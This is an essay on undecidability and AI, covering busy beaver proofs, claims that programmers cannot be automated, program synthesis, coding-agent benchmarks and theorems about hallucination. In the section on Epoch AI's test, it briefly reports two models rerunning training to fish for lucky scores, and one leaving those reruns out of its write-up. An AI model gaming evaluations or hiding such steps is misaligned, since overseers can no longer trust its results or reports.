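Anyone who could compute S(n) for every n could solve the halting problem. To check whether a program halts on a given input, they would build a Turing machine that writes the input on a blank tape and then runs the program. If the machine has n states, they would run it for S(n) steps, and if it hadn't halted by then, it never would. No algorithm solves the halting problem, so no algorithm computes S(n) for every n. An upper bound on S(n) would also suffice, so S(n) eventually outgrows every computable function.

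Each value is still a definite number that somebody might find, although experts have doubted that some values would be found. Radó wrote in 1963 that the fourth value seemed "entirely hopeless at present", even with high-speed computers. Allen Brady published a proof of it twenty years later. In 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the fifth value to be 47,176,870. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) quotes both forecasts before proving that the fifth value is 47,176,870.

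### Settling the fifth value

Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine in 1989 that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Brubaker's *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra* describes what it computes. The machine starts with x = 0 and divides x by 3 in each round. If the remainder is 0, it replaces x with (5x + 18)/3. If the remainder is 1, it replaces x with (5x + 22)/3, and if it is 2, the machine halts. This takes fifteen rounds, though one would expect about three.

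Proving that no five-state machine halts later required determining whether each of the others halts. A five-state machine has ten instructions, and each can take 21 forms, including blank, so there are 21^10 machines, or about 16.7 trillion. Many differ only in instructions that they never reach. The proof therefore starts with an empty table of instructions and fills in an entry only when a running machine reaches it. It also skips any machine that differs from another only in the names of its states. This leaves 181,385,789 machines.

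Programs called deciders then try to establish whether each machine halts. Most look for a set of situations that includes the starting position, that the machine can never leave, and in which it never halts. For example, suppose a machine in state A replaces a 0 with a 1, moves right and stays in state A, but halts if it reads a 1. Consider the situations in which it is in state A and there are only 0s under and to the right of its head. The machine starts in one of these, and every step leads to another without halting, so it runs forever. Like the sound analysers used on ordinary software, a decider may return no answer for a machine but never returns a wrong one.

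| How the proof settled the machine | Machines |
|---|---|
| Running it for up to 4,100 steps, until it halted or entered a recognisable loop | 175,373,808 |
| Tracking which short patterns of symbols can occur near the head | 6,003,729 |
| Using methods or settings chosen for the particular machine | 8,239 |
| Writing an individual proof | 13 |

The deciders left thirteen machines unresolved. One of them, Skelet #1, enters a loop only after about 5.4 × 10^51 steps, and the loop is more than 8 billion steps long. The last to be resolved was Skelet #17, which transforms a list of numbers in a complicated way and would halt only if the list reached a certain form. In *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number*, Xu (2024) proved on paper that it never halts.

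Volunteers did the work. In 2003 Georgi Georgiev, known as Skelet, had written a program that left 43 machines undecided. All thirteen hard machines were either among those 43 or among the ones he had marked as solvable by hand. In 2022 Tristan Stérin set up the website bbchallenge.org, where hundreds of people, most of them without an academic post, shared deciders and analyses. Maja Kądziołka and Jason Yuen wrote formal proofs for twelve of the thirteen machines in Coq, since renamed Rocq. In spring 2024 an anonymous contributor, mxdys, released a Coq proof of the whole result, including new deciders and a different proof for Skelet #17. Blanchard and colleagues report that mxdys's proof involved no AI code completion.

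The thirteen machines are the best evidence here for human insight, since people settled them after every decider had failed. But those deciders were only a particular set of programs, and according to Blanchard and colleagues, a later decider reportedly settles five of the thirteen automatically.

### The sixth value and Antihydra

The same method leaves about 33 billion six-state machines to consider. Some halt, but only after too many steps for anyone to run them to the end. Aaronson, in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, reports that in June 2025 mxdys found a machine that halts only after more steps than a tower of ten million 10s (10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, and so on), and a few days later found one that runs for far longer. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, a page kept by the same community, listed 608 undecided machines on 30 October 2026, or 1,303 if equivalent machines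 are counted separately.

One of these is Antihydra, which mxdys and another contributor, Racheline, identified in June 2024. Its behaviour comes down to a rule about whole numbers. Start with x = 8 and a counter at 0, then repeat:

- If x is even, add 2 to the counter and replace x with 3x/2.
- If x is odd, subtract 1 from the counter and replace x with (3x − 1)/2.
- If the counter is now −1, halt.

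The machine halts if the odd numbers ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. It begins as follows:

| x | 8 | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40 | 60 | 90 | 135 | 202 | 303 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter afterwards | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 11 |

Odd and even numbers seem to turn up about equally often, so the counter rises by about a half per round on average. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* reports a simulation of 2^38 rounds (about 275 billion), after which the counter stood above 2^37 (about 137 billion). For the machine to halt, the counter would have to fall by at least that much.

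We can calculate how unlikely this would be if a fair coin toss decided whether each number was odd or even. Let p be the chance that the counter ever falls one below its current level. Half the time it falls immediately. Otherwise it rises by 2 and must then fall three levels, which has probability p³. So p = ½ + ½p³, and the relevant solution is p = (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618. The chance of falling more than 2^37 levels is less than p^(2^37), a decimal with more than 28 billion zeros after the point.

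But the rule fixes every number in advance, with no coin flips, and nobody knows how to prove that a long run of mostly odd numbers never comes. Running the machine for longer can't prove it either, because that could only ever show that the machine halts. The rule resembles the one in the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem from 1937, which halves even numbers and replaces each odd x with 3x + 1. It is also close to Kurt Mahler's long-open question about the powers of 3/2.

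Experts' confidence that Antihydra runs forever therefore comes from a probability estimate, which a computer can make as easily as a person. But Blanchard and colleagues note that a bad probabilistic model can predict that a machine will certainly halt even though people have proved it never does. For another six-state machine, the estimated chance of running forever is three in five, which gives little basis for an intuitive judgment.

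Researchers use the name "Cryptids" for machines like Antihydra, whose halting seems to depend on a hard mathematical problem. BusyBeaverWiki lists about twenty Cryptids with six states. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the sixth busy beaver value, though they present this as continuing a tradition of such forecasts, the last two of which were wrong.

### Machines that encode mathematical problems

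Machines with more states can test famous conjectures. A 25-state machine searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and halts if it finds one, so it runs forever if and only if the conjecture is true. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly research bulletin, records that in September Joseph Shunia published a 120-state machine that halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. Alpöge's proof of the hypothesis, found with Claude two months later, therefore also shows that Shunia's machine never halts.

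Standard set theory, the axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly all of their theorems, cannot settle whether some machines halt. One such machine searches for a contradiction in these axioms, like the program that searches for one in Rocq's logic. If the axioms are consistent, the machine never halts, but they cannot prove this. Aaronson explains why they also cannot prove the value of a certain busy beaver number. Suppose that the machine has n states and that the axioms could prove the value of S(n). They could then also prove that the machine runs for more than S(n) steps, and hence forever, which would prove their own consistency.

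Adam Yedidia and Aaronson built the first explicit machine of this kind in 2016, with 7,910 states. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the record for the fewest states was 432 by August 2025 and fell from 335 to 215 between 11 and 21 October 2026. People used ChatGPT to find two of the three machines that brought it below 335, and Claude to help write formal proofs for all three. Set theory can prove the fifth busy beaver value, so the first value it cannot prove is between the sixth and the 215th, inclusive. Aaronson suggested in 2025 that it might be as early as the seventh, eighth or ninth.

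The symmetry objection applies to these machines too, since a program can take the consistency of set theory as an extra axiom, just as a mathematician can accept it without proof.

### What AI has settled

The early results of 2026 came from easier variants of the problem. In February Claude Opus 4.6 wrote formal proofs for the fourth value, though a participant in a Zulip Chat Archive (2026) discussion acknowledged that the original proof was in its training data. A March result is better evidence because it concerned open cases. In the language Fractran, a program is a list of fractions. The computer multiplies a number by the first fraction on the list that gives a whole number, repeats this with the result, and halts when no fraction gives a whole number. BusyBeaverWiki reports that Yuen used Claude to prove that the last 140 undecided Fractran programs of size 21 never halt.

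In August a contributor called carrino used Claude to finish a harder problem, the fourth value of the "beeping" busy beaver function, which is 32,779,478. This function gives the longest time a machine of a given size can run before it uses one of its states for the last time, even if the machine never halts. No algorithm can compute it for every size, even with an oracle that answers every halting question.

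AI also began to settle six-state machines. On 3 July mxdys solved one in Rocq with the help of a language model. By mid-August, according to BusyBeaverWiki, a model had produced proofs for 20 more machines (most still under review) and 32 other Rocq proofs. In the first half of the year, when the work relied mainly on conventional deciders and simulators, the number of undecided machines fell from 1,326 to 1,094. It then fell by another 486 in four months. Better conventional programs also contributed to that drop, so the difference doesn't measure AI's share. But according to BusyBeaverWiki, AI has helped far more than it did with the fifth value, especially on the last thousand machines.

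People still choose the machines, run the models and maintain the list of machines that remain undecided. When the deciders fail, language models as well as people can now write the kind of individual proof that the thirteen five-state machines needed.

The models have not settled the Cryptids. In August a contributor working with Claude reduced the number of undecided Fractran programs of size 23 from 21,233 to 13. Twelve of the 13 behave like Antihydra, with a counter that drifts away from the halting value, apparently at random. Neither people nor AI have settled Antihydra or any of those twelve. Such programs would support the claim that people see halting facts that machines miss if people could settle them and AI could not.

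## Program synthesis: the claim that programmers cannot be automated

Programmers rarely encounter anything like Antihydra at work. They write programs for a purpose, and they can usually explain why those programs stop. Several authors have taken this skill as a sign that programmers do something no computer can, and therefore that software will always need people to write it.

Eric Holloway, a fellow of the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, makes this argument in Mind Matters' *Human Ingenuity vs. the Computer’s Halting Problem*. Formally proving that even a simple program halts is very difficult, he says, yet programmers routinely write complex programs that must halt to succeed. He concludes that programmers have "some inexplicable ability" to solve particular instances of the halting problem, though he concedes that people can't solve every instance. Mind Matters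 (2018) had already answered that objection by calling people "partial halting oracles", somewhere between an ordinary computer and an oracle that settles every case. But Microsoft's Terminator, an ordinary program, also settled some cases and failed on others, so partial success doesn't show that programmers are more than machines.

Robert Marks, who directs the institute's centre for AI, starts from Rice's theorem in Salvo's *Cannot Compute* (2023). He adds creativity to the list of tasks beyond any algorithm and infers that AI cannot write more powerful AI. Rice's theorem does not show that creativity belongs on that list, so Marks turns to the Lovelace test, which counts a machine as creative if no expert programmer can explain its performance. He holds that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, fails this test because it only plays Go and could not tell the time unless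 its programmers had written code for that. That description fits AlphaGo, but language models answer many questions that nobody wrote code for.

The version closest to today's coding agents comes from the philosopher Andreas Keller. Keller (2026), in *Creativistic Philosophy*, asks whether programming can be completely automated, and argues roughly as follows:

1. A programming system takes a specification and should return a program that meets it.
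2. No algorithm can do this correctly for every specification. If it never returns a wrong program, it sometimes returns nothing, and if it always returns something, it is sometimes wrong.
3. Somebody can repair any particular gap or mistake, but no algorithm can repair all of them on its own.
4. Creative humans can.
5. So people will always have programming to do that machines cannot.

The second and third steps are correct. The fourth step has no supporting argument, only the words "unlike creative humans", and the symmetry objection applies to it directly.

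Some forum posts go further and conclude that nobody can program a general AI. They argue that its designer would have to decide in advance, for every possible input, when it should accept an answer and when it should keep asking, which would require solving the halting problem. But a designer can cap the number of questions, and people also stop asking without having solved the halting problem.

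Behind most of these arguments is an unstated premise, that to write programs one must be able to decide facts about arbitrary programs.

### Ewert's argument that makers surpass what they make

Winston Ewert, a programmer who has worked with Marks, accepts that human problem-solving may be an algorithm. The argument appears in a 2023 book chapter, excerpted in Ewert, in *Programmer*, and in an interview, Mind Matters' *The Human Mind's Sophisticated Algorithm And Its Implications* (2025):

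1. We can restate almost any intellectual question as a question about halting, as with Goldbach's conjecture.
2. People can answer some of these questions and not others, so the mind is a "partial halting detector".
3. The only way to obtain an accurate partial halting detector is to use a more powerful one.
4. So people can build only detectors weaker than their own, and AI will never match them.
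5. An AI cannot build a better AI either, so runaway self-improvement will not happen.

Ewert also infers that the human mind must come from an intelligence that isn't computational at all.

The symmetry objection does not work here, because Ewert puts people under the same theorem as machines. But the third step of the argument is false. Mind Matters' *AGI, the Halting Problem and the Human Mind* (2025) records Ewert as calling this step a novel conclusion. Suppose H is an accurate partial halting detector, or a sound analyser for halting. Build D around H as in the first section, but let D run forever if H answers "don't know". H can't give a definite answer about D running on D, since either answer would be wrong. So D runs forever on its own text, and H fails to detect this. Adding that fact to H produces a detector that is just as accurate and strictly more powerful. A short program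 can carry out the whole procedure, just as a computable function can carry out Post's "creative" step.

Ewert says in the interview that one can always extend a halting detector by adding another pattern, which is hard to reconcile with the third step. Here the new detector is right whenever H is, whether or not anybody knows it, which answers the natural objection that somebody has to know that the new pattern is right.

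Without outside information, a program and all its descendants can never establish more than some single program could list. But this limit isn't below human ability. Turing's enumeration of proofs, applied to the axioms of set theory, would eventually reach nearly every theorem mathematicians have proved, however slowly.

In 2025 Ewert thought progress in language models fitted the theory, since AI would keep getting more sophisticated without surpassing people. ID the Future's *Why AI and Darwinian Theory Share the Same Computational Limits* (2026) rebroadcast the argument in August. Ewert had named the busy beaver problem as one where people seem to reach the limits of their own algorithm. That same summer, language models were writing proofs that settled six-state machines people had not settled. One can still argue that people would have settled them eventually, but on Ewert's own measure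 of intelligence, the models had started to contribute answers their makers didn't have.

### Church's synthesis problem

Computer scientists have long asked whether a machine could do a programmer's job. In 1957 Alonzo Church posed what is now called the synthesis problem: given a requirement, find a circuit that satisfies it, or determine that none exists. *Synthesis of Infinite State Systems* (Drucker and Rabinovich, 2025) uses a general form of the problem, in which a specification S relates inputs to outputs and the question is whether some program P satisfies S(I, P(I)) for every input I.

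Program synthesis is undecidable if specifications may mention any computation. For example, a specification could require a program that prints 1 if program p halts on input x, and 0 if it does not. Either "print 1" or "print 0" meets this specification. A synthesiser that always returned the correct one would solve the halting problem, because we could run its program and read off the answer.

The gaps Keller describes are real, but human programmers have them too. No programmer alive could be sure of writing the right program to print 1 if Antihydra halts and 0 if it doesn't, even though that program would take only seconds to type.

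With a more limited specification language, a machine can do the whole job. J. Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber proved this in 1969 for systems that read one bit and write one bit at every moment, forever, as a simple controller might. Their specifications can refer to moments, to sets of moments and to which moment comes first, but can't add or multiply times. The algorithm works in four stages:

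1. Translate the specification into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the inputs and outputs and judges whether they comply.
2. Turn the automaton into a game. At each moment the environment picks an input bit, and then the program picks an output bit.
3. Work out which side can force a win, which is possible because the game has finitely many positions.
4. If the program's side wins, convert its winning strategy into a program.

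A program can meet the specification "output each input bit one moment late" by remembering one bit. If the specification is instead "output now the bit that will arrive next", the environment can always make the program fail by waiting for its output and then sending the other bit, so the algorithm reports that no program meets the specification.

Synthesis can require an enormous amount of computation. *Towards the Usage of Window Counting Constraints* (2024) notes that the first stage is nonelementary, meaning that no fixed tower of exponentials bounds its growth. In 1989, Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner studied linear temporal logic, a more modest language with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Synthesis from this language takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, the same kind of growth that Fischer and Rabin found for arithmetic without multiplication. In 1990, Pnueli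 and Rosner showed that the problem becomes undecidable again for systems made of several parts that each receive only some of the inputs.

Researchers have since made the problem easier by restricting the specifications further or by accepting only small programs as solutions. Drucker and Rabinovich instead extended the decidable cases to some systems with infinitely many states. But hardly anyone writes a website or a spreadsheet from a specification in temporal logic, and today's coding agents guess at a program, run it and revise it rather than use these algorithms.

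### Generating, testing and proving

Guessing works because whoever writes a program can choose which one to write. Suppose we want a program that takes a whole number n ≥ 0 and returns its whole-number square root, the whole number r with r² ≤ n < (r + 1)². Here are three attempts, where // means division rounded down.

```
A:  return n // 2

B:  r = 0
    while r*r < n:  r = r + 1
    return r

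C:  r = 0
    while (r+1)*(r+1) <= n:  r = r + 1
    return r
```

A few tests remove two of them:

| n | Correct answer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

C passes, and a short proof covers all other n. At the start r is 0, so r² ≤ n. The loop adds 1 to r only when (r + 1)² ≤ n, so r² ≤ n remains true. When the loop ends, (r + 1)² > n, which is the other half of the specification. The loop must end because n − r falls by 1 on each pass and never goes below zero.

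A fourth attempt, D, applies the Collatz rule to n + 1 until it reaches 1, then does the same as C. D has given the right answer on every input anyone has tried. It always halts if and only if the Collatz conjecture is true, so nobody knows whether D is correct.

Nobody needs to decide whether D is correct, since C does the same job. Rice's theorem applies to a procedure that must judge every program, including D, but a programmer, human or machine, can discard D without judging it. Any number of correct programs can be discarded this way as long as one is left. This also explains Holloway's "inexplicable ability", because programmers can tell that their loops stop by writing kinds of loops that obviously do.

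Most programmers and most coding agents stop after testing and never write the proof. Some of their errors get through as a result, but the verification projects showed that the obstacle to writing the proof is the effort it takes.

### What coding agents have done

At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the leading contest for university teams, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11. Contestants have to invent algorithms for unfamiliar problems, and the judges run their programs on hidden inputs with a time limit, so a program that loops forever fails. Anyone who accepted Holloway's argument would have expected an AI system to do badly at this.

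Contest problems are short, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures performance on longer work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Clark's *Import AI 455* (2026) gives the progression up to the spring of 2026, and Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports the figure from METR's November update.

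| Year | Model | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | about 6 hours |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about a working week |

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put the doubling time at about seven months. Faisal gives a recent figure of 3.6 months. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. She wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that this already looked much too low by March.

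The individual figures are rough. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's tests had few tasks that long. METR has since added longer ones, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The trend is more reliable. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, though a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Successive tenfold increases in the horizon may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from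 30 minutes to 5 hours.

In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. By 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that year that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing over almost all their coding to AI. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says that AI also increasingly writes the tests and checks the code.

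Some of this code makes AI itself run better, although Marks's argument ruled out any such improvement, however small. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a system that rewrote a piece of graphics-chip code used in AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure model. The new version beat the best human ones by more than 15 per cent. The expert engineers who had set the task said its strategy resembled the best humans' strategy, "but executed better". This is a modest improvement to one component, far from a runaway process.

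### Where models still fall short

Inventing a new training method is harder than speeding up an existing program. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether models could match a recent human invention they had never seen. That invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch told GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to develop a method that beat a strong existing one, and gave each model 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time and no internet access.

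On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain. Epoch put the figure at 15 per cent after correcting for the method's slower training and excluding an improvement that broke the rules. Fable 5's method produced no improvement. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol didn't mention its reruns in its write-up.

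Undecidability does not explain these results. Each training run stops after a fixed amount of computation and produces a score, so comparing two methods on this test is a finite task. A good method exists, since people found one. The newer GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably been trained on the SDPO paper but still didn't match its results, and no theorem about halting could explain why a model fails to reproduce a method it already knows. Owen and Bye infer that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them.

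The same goes for tasks that call for judgement. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two case studies in which agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected the research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations in METR's November tests, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

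Whether an evaluation is useful can't be an undecidable problem, because "useful" has no precise definition here and so the question isn't a decision problem at all. Newsroom America gives a more ordinary explanation. Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and this is easy when a computer can check the result and hard when success is vague or slow to appear. People do beat machines on these tasks, which would help a computability argument if the other causes of the gap had been removed, but they haven't been. The gap is also narrowing. METR rated the best models "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations a year ago and now rates Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

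### Coding tasks and programmers' jobs

METR gives several reasons why a model that can do a week-long task half the time cannot necessarily replace a programmer for a week. Its human testers were as unfamiliar with each project as a new hire, and an experienced employee would often be much faster. Its tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

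Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark trends with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own work. Extrapolated to September, the trends implied that the best models should have managed 26.7-hour tasks with 80 per cent reliability. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies that the models could really manage tasks of only about 12 and 9 minutes, respectively. The 80 per cent standard is stricter than the one in the table above, but it is closer to what an employer would want.

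Epoch AI tested AI models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models averaged 65 per cent of the marks. Two stronger models came out in November, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that they didn't meet the standard for an employee either.

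Employment depends on more than what the models can do. A company may keep its programmers to decide what to build or to check what the agents produce, and if code becomes cheaper it may start projects it would once have turned down. It may also stop hiring beginners long before any model can do a senior engineer's job. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found signs of this in US payroll records in 2025. By July of that year, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20 per cent from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers had held steady or grown. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for part of the fall. Undecidability can't explain the difference between the age groups, since the halting problem is no easier for older programmers than for younger ones.

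## Language models: the proofs that some errors are unavoidable

Programmers can test an agent's code, and a proof assistant can reject a bad proof, but often nothing checks a language model's answer to an ordinary factual question, and the model may make the answer up. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, but only if it knew the date. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations. Since 2024, several papers have offered proofs that language models cannot avoid them, and some authors have concluded that people must keep checking what the models write.

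### A ground truth built to disagree

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses a diagonal argument, the method behind the halting theorem. It treats a language model as a computable function that returns text for any text input. A second computable function, f, is the "ground truth" and gives the only correct answer to each question. The paper defines a model as hallucinating if, at every stage of its training, its answer differs from f's on at least one of infinitely many questions.

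The proof takes any list of models that a program can generate and builds an f that all of them get wrong. With three models and three questions, it works like this:

| | Capital of France? | 2 + 2? | Is a shark a fish or a mammal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **Paris** | 4 | fish |
| Model 2 | Paris | **5** | fish |
| Model 3 | Lyon | 4 | **mammal** |
| f | Lyon | 4 | fish |

The bold answers lie on the diagonal, and f has to differ from each of them. Model 1 answers "Paris" to the first question, so f's answer can be anything else, such as "Lyon". Model 2 answers 5 to the second, so f's answer can be 4, and Model 3 answers "mammal" to the third, so f's answer can be "fish". f now differs from every model on at least one question. The same method works for an endless list, with each stage of each model's training as a separate row. In a stronger version, f's answer to question n differs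 from the answers of all the first n models, which makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions. The result applies to any single model, since one model can be treated as a list of one.

Model 1 answered all three questions correctly in the ordinary sense, and it counts as hallucinating only because the construction made "Lyon" the right answer. The function f is also easy to compute by running the nth model on question n and changing the result, so some program that isn't on the list gets everything right. Although every model gets some f wrong, there is a program for each f that makes no mistakes.

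Xu and colleagues proved that no single training procedure can produce a matching model for every computable function. They also conclude that real models must hallucinate, because their formal world is part of the real one. This doesn't follow, because the theorem guarantees only that a given model will get some function wrong, and that function need not describe anything people want to know.

### From the theorem to human control

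Xu and colleagues write that language models "cannot be used automatically in any safety-critical decision-making" without "external aids like guardrails, fences, knowledge base, and human control". (Fences are lists of critical tasks that nobody should fully automate.) Human control is only one of these four aids. They also accept that their theorem does not apply to a model that learns about f from something other than training examples, such as a database. They do call the human role "paramount", but because human values are "arguably more complex than validity", which may be true but is not part of the diagonal argument.

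Other papers put more emphasis on the human role. A survey, *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), says the theorem reinforces the "indispensable role" of outside aids and "direct human intervention". Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026), in *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, argue from undecidability and incompleteness that language models are "incapable in principle of delivering guarantees". In their method, language models write down facts as logical statements, and human experts check them. They say this guarantees reliable information, since an expert who detects an error will correct it. But experts can miss errors, and no theorem about computation establishes how often they do.

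### Any reasoner, abstention and rare errors

The symmetry objection applies in full to the diagonal proof, which does not depend on neural networks or their training. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model as any computable map from texts to texts. That definition includes a person if an algorithm could reproduce the person's answers. Changing every one of those answers gives a computable f on which the person is always wrong. If no algorithm could reproduce the answers, the person would still disagree with every computable f on at least one question, because matching one on every question would make the answers computable.

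A model can also avoid falsehoods by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues write that "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", which have only learned to imitate a body of text. Their counterexample to the general claim is a machine with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, which says "I don't know" to everything else. Xu and colleagues accept that a model which never answers never hallucinates, but add that one which answers any question outside its training data will hallucinate "in some formal world". If the calculator answers 11 to 3 + 8, that is a hallucination only in a formal world where the correct answer isn't 11.

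For base models, Kalai and colleagues prove a limit of a different kind. They compare writing a valid answer with the simpler task of recognising one. Take an equal mix of valid answers and random errors, and label an answer valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Then

error rate ≥ 2 × (share of answers mislabelled) − V/E − δ

where V is the largest number of valid answers to any question, E is the smallest number of plausible wrong ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching its training text. Ordinary pretraining tends to make δ small. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is about 0.005. If the training text contains no clue to the date, the model can't tell the right date from the wrong ones, and the formula then forces a high error rate. A related result concerns facts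 that appear only once in the training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays do, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. People can't work out a stranger's birthday either.

The meaning of "hallucination" varies among these proofs. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces any statement absent from Wikipedia, so a true discovery would count as a hallucination.

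Further training can teach a model to abstain, but most tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can only help. They propose telling models to answer only if they are more than, say, 90 per cent confident, then awarding 1 point for a right answer and deducting 9 for a wrong one. A guess with probability p of being right then gains p − 9(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above 0.9. The termination competition penalised wrong answers in a similar way.

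A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still rarely make an error. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question after the twentieth will give a wrong answer only about once in a million questions. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, whatever the correct answers are and however often people ask each question, enough correct training data can bring the probability of error as close to zero as we like.

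Their proof uses a program that memorises its training examples, and the amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions. The proof also assumes that users ask questions with the same frequencies as in the training data. It therefore doesn't show how to build a reliable model, but it does show that the diagonal argument sets no lower limit on the error rate. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies the error rate directly. It considers programs that learn to produce valid sentences of an unknown language from examples, and proves that tolerating a higher rate of errors makes more collections of languages learnable.

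### A fixed budget for each token

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, argue from computing time instead. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For an input of N tokens, they calculate that a model performs about N² × d operations to choose the next token, where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. The difficulty of the question makes no difference. One small Llama model performed 109,243,372,873 operations on any input of 17 tokens. The argument then runs as follows:

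1. Some tasks need more than N² × d operations.
2. A model can't carry out such a task correctly, though it may happen to give the right answer.
3. Checking a solution is often at least as hard as finding it.
4. So a second model can't reliably check the first one's work either.

Their theorem states that a model "will unavoidably hallucinate" on a task of size n that needs n³ steps or more, where n is smaller than N. But n³ can exceed N² × d only if N is larger than d. For an input of 17 tokens, n³ is at most 4,096, far below 109 billion.

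Some tasks need more computation than a model can do for one token, but a model can write many tokens and does more computation for each. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. The Sikkas doubted that reasoning would overcome the limit, because each step has the same limit and models can't write enough steps for many complex tasks. The first reason is weak, since an ordinary computer also does a small, fixed amount of work at each step and can still do complex tasks by taking many steps. The second is a real constraint, but it depends on how much computing somebody will pay for. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell says of long reasoning, "It works. It improves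 things", though the written steps may not reflect what happens inside the model.

Tools also help. The Sikkas cite the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves to solve with n discs. A model that can run code only needs to write a short program that lists the moves.

The claim about checking is wrong for one of the Sikkas' examples, matrix multiplication. The usual method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices A and B takes about n³ steps, but in 1977 Rusins Freivalds showed how to check a claimed product C in about n². His method picks a random column r of 0s and 1s and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong, the two differ at least half the time, so repeating the test with twenty random columns leaves less than one chance in a million of missing the error. Another of their examples is checking that a salesman's route through 20 cities is the shortest, which they say means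 comparing about 10¹⁷ routes. That number applies to a checker who uses no shortcuts, and a proof that no shorter route exists could make the comparison unnecessary.

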